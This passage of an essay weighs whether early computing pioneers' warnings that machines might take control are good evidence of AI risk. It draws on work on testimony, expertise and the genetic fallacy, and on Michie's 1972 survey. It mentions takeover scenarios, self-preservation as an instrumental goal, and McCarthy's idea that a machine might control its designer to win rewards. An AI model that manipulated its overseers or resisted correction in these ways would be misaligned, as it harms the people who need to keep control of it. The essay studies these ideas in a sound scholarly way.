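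Coady himself held that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, much as eyesight is, so a hearer need not first prove that the speaker is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* classes this view as non-reductionism, and adds that the hearer loses the right to believe once he has good reason for doubt. Coady argued that people could not communicate, and perhaps could not even learn a language, unless most of what they told one another about plain, observable things were true. The reviewer objected that brains wired from birth to a computer simulation could teach one another a language even though everything they said about the world was false.

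Coady's argument for trusting testimony by default covers what is evident and observable, and he accepted that it leaves room for massive error about theoretical matters. A claim about what machines that do not yet exist would do is very far from observable. Default trust also doesn't help when experts contradict each other, as Goldman points out, and Samuel contradicted Wiener. So whether readers follow Coady or Hume, they need a specific reason to think that Wiener was reliable on this subject.

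### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asked how a layperson might find such reasons when two experts disagree. In his main sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to reach true answers to new questions about it. He also allowed a weaker sense, in which an expert merely knows the existing evidence and what the leading researchers think of it. In 1951 there was hardly any research on machines escaping control, so nobody could have been much of an expert on it even in the weaker sense. Goldman's layperson can look at the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, and their credentials, interests, biases and past record.

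Experts' arguments can help a layperson judge between them even when he only partly understands those arguments. He may be unable to check a technical premise but still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other has no reply. To apply this test to the pioneers, one would need to know how well they answered competent critics. Turing answered nine objections well in his 1950 paper, but they were objections to the idea that machines could think. The paper contains no comparable defence of the claim that machines would take control.

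The agreement of other experts adds weight only if they might have disagreed had the claim been false, so it matters who else held the worry and whether they got it from one another. Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement too, because examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners regard as the field's methods and facts. The Royal Society elected Turing a fellow in 1951, the year of his May talk on the BBC, but the fellows who voted for him were recognizing his 1936 work on what machines can compute, not endorsing his view of *Erewhon*.

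Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a layperson has for trusting them. Only specialists can say today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right earns trust on the next one. Laypeople can now check what the pioneers said about the future abilities of machines in this way, but not what they said about losing control of them. If the pioneers were right about losing control, the confirmation may come too late to be useful.

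To apply any of this, a layperson has to judge which objections were competent, or which past forecasts resemble the present one, and that may take some of the expertise he lacks. Goldman called the outcome of his own inquiry "decidedly mixed".

### What were they experts in?

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Researchers tested these claims and found no such effects. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) treats Pauling as a model trespasser, someone competent in one field who passes judgement in another where they lack competence. Ballantyne counts a person as an expert in a field only if they have enough of the relevant evidence and the skill to interpret it.

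Pauling is an imperfect comparison for Turing, because medicine already had experts who could correct Pauling, while AI risk had none in 1951. AI risk better fits what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, one that needs evidence or skills from several fields. His example is the cause of the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. The forum post *On "Epistemic Trespassing" and Intellectual Modesty* adds the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable energy. An expert in just one of the relevant fields is better placed than a layperson to say how to do this, but still trespasses by answering alone. The pioneers were in much the same position on AI risk.

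The worry combines at least four claims: that machines can match or exceed human intelligence, that they will do things their makers did not foresee, that people will be unable or unwilling to stop them, and that the result will be catastrophic. Turing and Wiener had expertise on the first two. Turing knew from theory that one machine could imitate any other calculating machine, and from practice that machines often surprised him. Most educated people around 1950 thought that a computer could do only what its programmers had already worked out. Turing's knowledge gave him grounds for thinking that someone could build the kind of powerful machines that Butler and Čapek had only imagined.

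Suppose, for illustration, that a reader in 1951 gives each of the four claims a probability of one half, assuming the ones before it are true. The whole worry then has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 6 per cent. If Turing and Wiener convince the reader completely of the first two claims, the probability quadruples to 25 per cent. Their technical authority can't raise it further unless it also covers what happens after a machine starts to misbehave.

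Wiener was an expert on part of this question. He had founded a science of control, and during the war he had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, which must fire at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. Few people knew more about what goes wrong when a correction comes late, so his warning that people might not be able to stop a fast machine in time was within his expertise. Whether governments and companies would build such machines anyway, and give them important work, was a question about politics and business, on which he was an intelligent observer like many others.

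Arguably, expertise of any kind also helps very little with a question like this one. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts are prone to much the same biases. This goes too far as an objection to experts in general, since a doctor who picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands, to borrow an example from Goldman, is not guessing. But doctors find out fairly soon whether their patients recover, while somebody predicting the effects of thinking machines gets no such correction. Mizrahi's point is therefore strongest for the sort of judgement that people quote the pioneers for.

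A recent survey suggests that even AI experts may know little about the arguments over AI's dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. All of them knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms, but 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The respondents least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried.

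The survey is small, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. It doesn't show that learning the ideas makes people worry, since people who already worry are more likely to read about them. It does show that people can be skilled at building AI without being familiar with the arguments about risk. This weakens the authority of AI engineers who see no danger, which campaigners may like, but it also weakens the authority of Turing and Good, so far as that rests on their skill with machines. The safety researchers in Field's sample knew the most about the dangers but somewhat less than the others about machine learning. Expertise tends to be split in this way on Ballantyne's hybridized questions.

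Ballantyne does not object to people investigating questions outside their field, only to their holding confident opinions about them. Wiener meets this standard, as does Turing in his May talk. Turing said "if it comes at all", and Wiener made his main warning conditional. Good was less cautious and used the word "unquestionably". A reader who gives weight to Wiener's and Turing's expertise should also consider how little they claimed on the basis of it.

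### What a name adds to an argument

Imagine a nurse who says that a patient has a fever because she has just read 39°C on a thermometer. To someone across the room, her word is good evidence. Once he walks over and reads the thermometer himself, her word adds nothing. If the thermometer is faulty, it has misled her too, and she would have said the same thing. In the language of probability, the reading screens off her opinion:

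P(fever | reading and nurse's opinion) = P(fever | reading)

An argument can screen off an expert in the same way. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts who meet good arguments tend to be persuaded. Someone who knows only that an expert believes a claim can therefore infer that there is probably a good argument for it somewhere. Someone who has the whole argument in front of him and can judge it has no need of that inference:

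P(claim | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim | argument)

The expert's belief then has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Wiener's argument about fast machines with the wrong purpose comes close to this ideal. Its premises are that machines can outpace people and that people are bad at saying exactly what they want, and an ordinary reader can check both against experience. The argument would be nearly as good if someone with no expertise had published it in 1960. A reader who finds it convincing, and then becomes surer because Wiener believed it, has probably counted the same reasons twice.

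Turing's sentence about machines taking control, by contrast, came with too little argument for readers to judge the claim mostly on its merits, so anyone persuaded by it is relying on Turing's name. This is awkward for campaigners, because the pioneers' most quotable line is also the one that depends most on authority, and it concerns the part of the question where Turing's authority was weakest.

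But screening off is rarely complete. It requires a reader who can judge the argument, and people often overestimate how well they can do that. An argument about machines may look sound only because the reader has never heard the best objection to it. A leading expert is more likely to have heard the objection, so if he still believes the conclusion, that is some evidence that the objection fails. Goldman makes a related point in defence of laypeople, arguing that a novice's trust in an expert is not blind if the novice has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons, even without knowing what those reasons are.

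An expert may also know things he never wrote down. After decades of work, people develop a feel for which steps in an argument are safe, and they cannot always explain it. Wiener's published article may contain only a fraction of what convinced him, which is probably the best reason to give his opinion some weight even after reading the article. His unstated knowledge would have come from his work on gun-aiming, feedback and neurology, and from conversations with people who built computers. He might well have learned from these how machines fail and how slowly people notice, but he had no experience of a machine that resisted correction.

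Some philosophers would give authority a much larger role. Linda Zagzebski, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, holds that the word of a genuine authority should replace a person's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Jennifer Lackey objects that a churchgoer would then be justified in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who told him that women are inferior to men. The dispute hardly matters for AI risk, because even Zagzebski's rule applies only to an authority on the subject. A reader who applied it to Wiener would also have to explain why he did not apply it to Samuel, who disagreed with Wiener.

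### Warnings against one's own field

Hume advised suspicion of witnesses who "have an interest in what they affirm", and modern evidence supports him. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. By the same reasoning, an unfavourable report from a drug company is unusually believable. English and American courts have long treated statements against a speaker's interest as an exception to the rule against hearsay, on the theory that people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless those things are true.

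A founder of computing who warns about computers seems to fit this description. If the danger were imaginary, he would have good reason to keep quiet, so his warning should have a high likelihood ratio. People make the same point about Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) recounts that he said he had left Google because of the potentially devastating effects of its AI systems. It also quotes Nick Clegg, who dismissed many such predictions as speculative while he was president of global affairs at Meta, which was building AI. Samuel, too, worked for a computer manufacturer.

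But a scientist who warns that his invention may one day rule the world is also advertising it, because the warning implies that the invention is very powerful. Goldman notes that whole fields may exaggerate their evidence to outsiders when they compete for money and recognition. People also enjoy telling strange stories, such as one about machines taking over the world. Hume thought that people enjoy surprise and wonder so much that they readily believe and repeat marvels, and that they delight in exciting the admiration of others. These motives would operate whether or not the danger was real, so they lower the likelihood ratio.

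One way to tell whether a warning went against the speaker's interests or promoted his work is to look at what he wanted people to do. Turing in his May talk and Good in 1965 both wanted people to build thinking machines, which meant more of their own kind of work, so neither statement really went against its speaker's interests. Wiener wanted people to hand less over to machines. He had already publicly refused, in 1947, to share his work with a company developing guided missiles, so he was evidently willing to annoy possible patrons. He did enjoy being a public sage, and his warnings sold books, but self-interest explains his position less well than it explains Turing's and Good's.

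Good's 1998 notes give the least reason to suspect an ulterior motive. He was 81, had no machine to promote and left the notes unpublished, so he gained nothing by recording his suspicion in them.

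## Is it a fallacy to judge the worry by where it came from?

Students in introductory logic courses learn to avoid the genetic fallacy ("genetic" as in "genesis"), which is judging a claim solely by its origin. Quoting Turing to show that machines may take control looks like a clear case, because his opinion has no effect on what the machines will do.

The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term "genetic fallacy" in their 1934 textbook, *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*, according to *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. The critic Mortimer Adler had complained of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" eight years earlier. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains that the term at first described only the mistake of confusing the logical structure of a scientific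 theory with the history of how people arrived at it. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its tail. The dream is part of the theory's history, but the case for the theory rests on how benzene behaves.

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis, drew much the same distinction in 1938 between the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification". Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, reports a suggestion that Reichenbach had a political reason to care about it. If a theory's validity doesn't depend on who proposed it, nobody can dismiss it as "Jewish science".

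Later textbooks widened the term to different degrees. In some, it covers only attempts to discredit a belief by its origin, while in others it also covers attempts to support one. Klement notes that one textbook with the narrower definition explains the fallacy on the grounds that an idea's origin is irrelevant to its viability. If that were so, supporting an idea by its origin would be just as fallacious, and so would every appeal to Turing.

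It is fallacious to argue "Turing believed that machines would take control, so they will", because his opinion doesn't settle the matter. "Turing believed it, so it is somewhat more likely" is a weak appeal to authority and may be sound. A reader who starts out thinking a machine takeover is 10 per cent likely and gives Turing's opinion a likelihood ratio of 1.5 ends at about 14 per cent. This second argument still needs a premise that links his opinion to the truth. In Klement's version, the premise is that the belief came from a reliable process, meaning one that yields many more true beliefs than false ones.

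The Friesian School's *Forms of the Genetic Fallacy* uses a stricter definition that counts arguments from authority as a form of the fallacy, but it grants that they can be very good reasons to believe something. These claims are compatible because a reason to believe something doesn't have to be what makes it true, just as a weather forecast is a good reason to expect rain but doesn't cause it. People who quote Turing as evidence are offering a reason to believe, so the stricter definition does little to weaken their argument.

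Anyone who judges Turing's worry by its origin does have to say what process produced it. Ward borrows the example of a driver who thinks his car needs servicing because he hears a clunking noise, which both causes and justifies his belief. Turing's belief that machines can surprise their makers was similarly justified by its cause, since machines had often surprised him. His belief that they would take control lacked this kind of support, because no machine had ever taken control of anything and the source he pointed to was a novel.

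### When an origin removes support

Anyone who cites the pioneers' worry as evidence implies that they worried because they had understood something about machines. A critic may offer a different explanation, for example that they had read *Erewhon* or enjoyed shocking people. In most arguments this answer would be a textbook genetic fallacy, but Klement argues that it is legitimate when the other side has already relied on how a belief arose, because the critic is then disputing one of their premises. So when campaigners invoke Turing's authority, it is fair to ask where he got the idea.

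A traveller reads ten past four on a station clock and believes it. A porter then tells him that the clock stopped last week. It would have shown ten past four whatever the time was, so the reading has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the traveller should return to what he believed before he looked. But it may well be ten past four, because learning that the clock has stopped does not show that the reading is wrong.

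The porter has given him what philosophers call a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives its general form as two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief, and the epistemic premise is that this process does not track the truth. If both are true, the person is not justified in holding the belief. Kahane's simplest case is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin.

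A debunking argument doesn't show whether a belief is false. Klement's example is a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and is right about half the time. To show from its origin alone that a belief is probably false, one would need a process that yields mostly false beliefs. Such processes are rare, though Klement suggests a teenager determined to disagree with his parents about everything as a possible example.

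The causal premise is hard to establish because the debunker has to show that the belief came from a process that doesn't track the truth, and that no truth-tracking process also supported it. Kahane discusses a theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease drew Marx to the subject, he may have later found good reasons that sustained his belief. Every belief has some irrelevant causes. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity.

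Tracing the worry to Butler's novel could undermine Turing's sentence about control, but probably not Wiener's main warning. Turing gave almost no argument of his own for that sentence, so if he took the idea from Butler, it has little more support than Butler gave it. Wiener also knew Butler's work, but he supported his warning with arguments about learning programs, slow human reactions and badly chosen goals, so Butler at most led him to consider the problem.

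The philosopher Roger White is more doubtful about debunking in general. In a 2010 article, *You Just Believe That Because…*, he argued that learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief does not by itself oblige anyone to give the belief up. The discovery matters if it gives them reason to think they have misjudged their evidence. Someone who first feared AI because of a film, and later worked through Wiener's argument, should perhaps check the argument again, but if it still seems sound, the film's influence is irrelevant.

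Kahane warns that both sides of a dispute can have debunking explanations, and both do here. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous, offers such explanations for why people reject the worry. He points out that AI researchers' careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed development. He compares them to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and to oil companies that dismissed climate change. He also cites optimism bias and suggests that some people reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their self-worth.

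Some of this is plausible, but the comparison with tobacco works only if we already know that the sceptics are wrong. Profit explains why the tobacco companies denied that smoking causes cancer, but medical research proved them wrong. Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker than the evidence about existing ones. In 1941 C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is mistaken and then explaining how he came to be so. Yampolskiy only partly avoids this, because he answers the sceptics' arguments but first spends several pages on what is wrong with the sceptics. Interests also don't all lead people to the same view. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, who presumably has many stock options, was among those who warned of an intelligence explosion.

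### Eugenics, transhumanism and who came first

The best-known attack on the origins of today's thinking about advanced AI comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In 2023 they proposed the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. In a paper published in *First Monday* in April 2024, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can, rests on values "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They say that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes therefore remain widespread in the movement to build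 AGI.

The paper is mainly about why people want AGI. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, presents it on a web page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in the field. Fear of AI is relevant because many people in these circles both want AGI and dread what it might do. Gebru and Torres accuse the movement of using the language of safety to evade accountability. According to the summary on Kris Yotam's wiki, they also claim that its members use the threat of human extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects.

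An obvious answer is that neither transhumanists nor eugenicists invented the worry, and the dates support this. Globaia, which published a guide to the paper's terms, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. Turing had talked about machines taking control by 1951, and Wiener had compared a learning machine to a genie by 1954. Eugenics is older than both men's remarks, but Francis Galton coined that word only in 1883, twenty years after Butler first wrote about machines ruling over people.

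This answer would refute a critic who said people fear losing control of machines only because transhumanists taught them to. But Gebru and Torres make a claim about a present-day movement, and dates from the 1950s have almost no bearing on it. King James I of England published an attack on tobacco in 1604, so the Nazis, who also campaigned against smoking, did not invent the idea. That doesn't clear the Nazi campaigners of racism. Likewise, someone today could adopt Turing's worry and combine it with repugnant values.

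The critics' argument has a similar limit. The Blog of the APA gives the Nazi bans on smoking as an example of a bad origin that doesn't matter, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful. If the arguments about AI escaping control are good, they remain good even if some of the people who repeat them are unpleasant. Gebru and Torres also do not claim that AGI would be safe. They urge researchers to work on systems with defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols, rather than on one that is supposed to know everything.

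The evidence about AI risk isn't overwhelming, however, so the worry's origins probably matter more here than they do with smoking. Kahane observes that a belief's history matters most when people run out of reasons and fall back on intuition. This happens often with questions of value, such as whether a future full of digital minds would be better than one full of people. If eugenic thinking shaped someone's intuition about that, and nothing else supports the intuition, learning this history is a good reason to distrust it. The claim that people might be unable to stop a fast machine depends much less on intuition. A movement's size may also be weaker evidence if its members agree mainly because they read the same books and go to the same parties.

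Evidence about an idea's past is not enough to establish what it means today. Klement mentions another sense of "genetic fallacy", in which someone confuses a thing's origins with its nature. In an example from the logician T. Edward Damer, one person reproaches another for planning to wear a wedding ring because such rings once symbolised the chains that stopped wives from running away. Most people who wear one mean nothing of the kind. By the same reasoning, tracing an ideology back to eugenics cannot show what AI researchers think now, though surveys of their attitudes or studies of what their systems do to people might. Globaia notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views in question, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to them.

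In a reply published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan accuses Gebru and Torres of treating very different philosophies as a single movement. If Brennan is right, there may be no single movement with origins to trace. This objection challenges Gebru and Torres's claim about the present more directly than anything about Turing does.

People can consistently call the eugenics argument a genetic fallacy and still cite Turing, even though both are arguments from origins, if they can show that Turing's belief came from knowledge. Klement thinks arguments from a good origin are far more likely to succeed than arguments from a bad one, because a reliable process makes a belief probable, while an unreliable one leaves open whether the belief is true. People who cite Turing would still have to accept a modest conclusion and explain what he knew about control.

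### An old worry that has not come true

Critics can also use Wiener's warnings to make today's look foolish. In about 2023, Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past panics over new technologies, published a piece on him, which Freethink reprinted as *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. It describes an essay on the machine age that Wiener drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949 but that the paper never ran. He wrote that machines would do what we ask, "and not what we ought to ask them to do", and foresaw factories almost without workers, mass unemployment and "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". Pessimists Archive concludes that his prophecies, like Butler's, "didn't come true", and adds sarcastically that this time, like last time, is different.

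The piece groups together predictions that have fared differently. Automation has not caused unemployment on the scale Wiener feared, so he deserves blame for that prediction, though it concerns a different harm. His remark about machines doing what we ask describes something programmers experience every day. His warning about control was conditional, and it could be proved wrong only if people built the kind of machine he described and came to no harm.

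Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will burst if the water ever rises above 30 metres. If seventy dry years follow, the dam's survival is no evidence that it is sound, because a weak dam would have survived them too. Most of the years since 1960 likewise did not test Wiener's warning, because few machines were both powerful enough to do great harm and too fast for anyone to stop. One exception came on 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs helped drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent, most of it within minutes. Wiener was right that machines could act faster than their supervisors, but prices recovered most of the loss that afternoon. Episodes like this count slightly against the idea that losing control for a while must end in catastrophe.

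Pessimists Archive can also be used to argue that, because people have panicked about many new technologies and most of the panics came to nothing, this one probably will too. This is a reasonable starting point, but the collection is a biased sample because people don't call a warning a panic once it has come true. For example, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, so his warning would seem out of place in a collection of panics.

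The inference relies on a debunking argument that people fear whatever is new, so they would have feared thinking machines whether or not the machines were dangerous. This may well explain why a newspaper reported Wiener's views under the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". It is a poor explanation of Wiener's own worry, because he helped to create the new technology and was delighted by artificial hands. It also doesn't fit Turing, who Proudfoot thinks was making fun of the panic.

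A reader who commented on the piece drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. The reader wrote that people have foreseen the consequences of superintelligent AI for so long that this "if anything suggests that such concerns are grounded". That would follow if false worries tended to die out sooner than true ones, as they do when experience can refute them. People stopped fearing that train travel would suffocate passengers after enough passengers had travelled safely. But fear of the end of the world has lasted for thousands of years because everyday experience can't disprove it, and for most of its history the worry about machines couldn't be disproved that way either.

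Wiener answered the objection about Butler's failed prophecy in his 1959 lecture. He opened by admitting that machines had not taken over, then argued that they had changed since Butler wrote. His reply was reasonable, since no machine of Butler's day could learn to beat its maker at checkers.

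## Were the worried pioneers typical, and did they think independently?

Quoting Wiener is a fair way to report what the field believed if most people in early computing shared his fears, but it misleads readers if nearly all of them thought he was wrong, even when the quotation is accurate. Quoting only people who agree with a claim is selective sampling, and quoting Wiener carefully doesn't correct for it. The remedy is to choose a group without regard to its members' views, and then find out what they think.

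### Michie's poll

Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists answered a questionnaire in 1972 about the future of machine intelligence. Donald Michie reported the results in *Nature* in "Machines and the Theory of Intelligence" (1973), where he described the respondents as working in the field or close to it. Michie had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park and later helped to found Edinburgh University's department of machine intelligence.

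One question concerned the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

The 1972 poll is the best available evidence of what early AI researchers thought as a group. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts, knew of no other expert survey about the arrival of human-level AI between then and 2005. The poll suggests that worry about a takeover was fairly common among people who knew the technology, but that Turing and Wiener did not speak for roughly half the field.

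Most respondents expected success in machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. About half saw more than a negligible risk of takeover, so some presumably held both views, as Good more or less did in 1965.

In his very short account of the poll, Michie gave no exact counts for the takeover question and did not say how many people skipped it. If only 40 of the 67 answered and half of those were worried, then 20 people, or 30 per cent of the 67, would have said they were worried. We would not know whether the 27 who skipped the question found it silly or too hard.

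He also did not explain how he chose the 67, how many others he approached, or whether they answered anonymously. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a page from a project that collects evidence about AI's future, lists it as unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), a study based on archives in New York and London, settles this by showing that Michie had already used the same questionnaire at a conference in Italy in June 1972. The field was small, so he probably knew many of the people he asked, and some of them may have heard his views on the subject.

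The three answers that Michie reported leave a wide gap between "negligible" and "substantial". If respondents had no other choice, someone who put the risk at 3 per cent had to pick one of those words, and someone else with the same estimate could easily have picked the other. The word "ultimate" set no date, so a respondent could call the risk substantial while expecting no harm for 300 years.

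The question also did not measure how bad respondents expected a takeover to be. The word "risk" implies that it would be unwelcome, but AI risk here means the risk of a catastrophe. A respondent who expected machines to run human affairs well might still have ticked "substantial".

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) includes a table of estimates for the arrival of human-level AI. According to AI Impacts, the table appears to come from Michie's poll, published the same year, so it is probably not a second poll. In their own study, Firschein and colleagues asked experts when various AI products would appear and whether their applications were desirable. They used the Delphi method, in which experts usually see a summary of one another's answers and then answer again.

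In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) found that a later collection of AI predictions included Michie's poll twice, once under the names of Firschein and his co-author Stephen Coles. She also gives the number of respondents as 63 instead of 67, perhaps because four people skipped the question about dates.

### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Michie first used his questionnaire at a conference held from 11 to 15 June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, a Rockefeller Foundation property on Lake Como. Powell names ten participants, nine of them from AI research and the computer industry. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie gave everyone two copies of the questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. Comparing them could show how far a few days of conversation had changed people's answers.

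Among Michie's papers, Powell found an outline of the discussion written by Cordell Green, a computer scientist from Stanford. The group feared that people would lose freedom as they transferred decisions to machines, and lose control because they could no longer understand complex systems. It worried that autonomous networks running cities might disregard human values. It also listed the risks that machines might help "political megalomaniacs", that democratic governments might become tyrannical with better means of detection and persuasion, and that countries might engage in cut-throat competition in machine intelligence.

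About half of these fears are about AI risk. The fear that a megalomaniac would use a computer to dominate his country is not, because he would still control the computer. The fears about incomprehensible systems and autonomous networks are much closer to Wiener's, though the group pictured something less dramatic than human extinction. In Michie's version for *Nature*, city dwellers come to depend on networks that run telephones, traffic, police and banking, and nobody can fully understand or control the networks any more. He proposed audits of computer programs and research on programs that could understand other programs.

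So a group of AI researchers whom Michie had not chosen for their pessimism produced a list of dangers that included loss of control. The list is limited evidence, though. In April 1971, while still seeking support for the conference in Italy, Michie had described its subject entirely in terms of possible threats, which probably led participants to think of dangers. The conference reading also included Good's 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines. The list shows which dangers the group thought worth mentioning, but not how probable they thought each one was.

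Several people doubted that the meeting was worthwhile. Balfour was unsure whether the time was right for it. Powell reports that John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop and by then ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, thought it was "too early to speculate". She takes that phrase from a 2016 book by Margaret Boden, who also wrote that McCarthy had refused to attend. Powell found that he did attend, so Boden's book is a weak source for his exact words.

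The opinion itself was certainly McCarthy's. He had told Michie in April that policy on human-level AI could wait until people knew more about it, and that he was somewhat doubtful about the conference. But he then speculated freely that AI would help people foresee the consequences of their policies, and that machines were unlikely to develop a human-like desire for power. He did think it potentially dangerous to build a machine that improved itself in ways its makers did not understand. If such a machine worked to make its designer press a reward button, controlling him might be easier than pleasing him.

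At the end, the participants signed a cautious joint conclusion and shared it with the foundation. They acknowledged that developments in computing could now be seen to have increasingly important social consequences, but they did not call for any action because they thought machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

Powell argues that the claim that it was too early was "disingenuous" and partly a response to threats to funding. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, was reviewing British AI research for its public funders. In his report, submitted in 1972 and published the next year, he recommended moving money away from building robots and was especially critical of Michie's work. Meanwhile, the subject of the conference changed. Michie first wanted to call it "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", and his early plans mentioned only threats, such as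 unemployment and military dangers. By the time the conference met, its title referred to "social implications", and Green's outline gave roughly equal space to benefits, including computer aids for artists and a richer mental life for ordinary citizens.

The timing fits Powell's explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial, and she writes only that Lighthill's report "might have influenced" Michie. Someone who spends two years planning a conference may also sincerely conclude that it should discuss benefits. The explanation works less well for McCarthy, whose optimism Powell treats as a separate cause. He thought that nobody could make sensible rules for a machine before knowing how to build it. He may have been mistaken, but we needn't doubt that he believed it.

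If money did influence the participants, the muted conclusion is poor evidence that they were calm. Researchers who depend on grants have a reason to play down the dangers of their work in a document that a funder will read. Ticking "substantial" on a colleague's questionnaire is much less risky than signing a warning, so Michie's poll is probably the better guide to what such researchers privately thought.

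Few of them seem to have thought very hard about the risk of takeover, even though half the field may have considered it substantial. Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour had told him that the others showed little support for the idea. He then tried to hold a second conference, in Greece, in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants.

### The Dartmouth participants

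Michie's respondents are anonymous, so nobody can look up their reasons. A researcher can also avoid cherry-picking among named people by fixing a list before checking what anyone on it believed. The participants in the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College make a natural list, because they qualify by having been there at the start of AI research, not by having warned about it. The list does not include the three most quoted pioneers, Turing, Wiener and Good. Turing had died in 1954.

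Powell, following the historian Ronald Kline, names ten official participants: Herbert Gelernter, McCarthy, Minsky, Trenchard More, Allen Newell, Nathaniel Rochester, Samuel, Oliver Selfridge, Herbert Simon and Ray Solomonoff. Claude Shannon is not on the list, although he helped to organise the workshop, so a count of eleven is also reasonable.

Minsky belongs among the worried. In a 1984 afterword to a story by Vernor Vinge, he warned that when people leave the choice of means to a powerful servant, they may discover too late that it has misunderstood their goals. His most famous remark on the subject is weaker evidence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that if we were lucky, the machines might decide to keep us as pets. The article, by Brad Darrach, is a bad source. Muehlhauser points out that Darrach even called Turing "Ronald", and Minsky denied the quotations attributed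 to him.

Solomonoff, who devised a general mathematical theory of learning from data, was worried too. He wrote in 1966 that very intelligent machines were not coming soon, but that their dangers were very serious and people should think about them before they arose. He is much less famous than Turing, so a campaigner looking for a quotation could easily miss him.

Samuel, by contrast, publicly rejected Wiener's warnings. McCarthy saw a possible danger in self-improving machines but was mostly reassuring. *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a memorandum kept among his computer files and presumably written by him, predicts that AI will eventually do any intellectual task humans can, and do it faster. It also says that people could keep AI from getting out of hand if they wanted to.

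Shannon is hard to classify. In the early 1960s he considered what we would do if machines became smarter than us and started to take over. Muehlhauser quotes him as answering that that bridge was a long way off, "if we ever have to cross it at all". His later remark comparing humans to dogs shows that he came to expect robots to outrank people, but it doesn't show that he minded.

| Recorded view on losing control to machines | Dartmouth participants |
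|---|---|
| Warned about it | Minsky, Solomonoff |
| Rejected it, or was mostly reassuring | Samuel, McCarthy |
| Thought it remote, then expected robots to outrank people | Shannon |
| No clear and well-known statement | Gelernter, More, Newell, Rochester, Selfridge, Simon |

Simon wrote a lot about automation, but mainly about its effects on work and organisations, so he belongs with those whose opinion on control is unknown. If Shannon and all six of the others privately worried, nine of the eleven were worried, and if none of them did, two were. The record therefore supports only a wide range, from 18 to 82 per cent.

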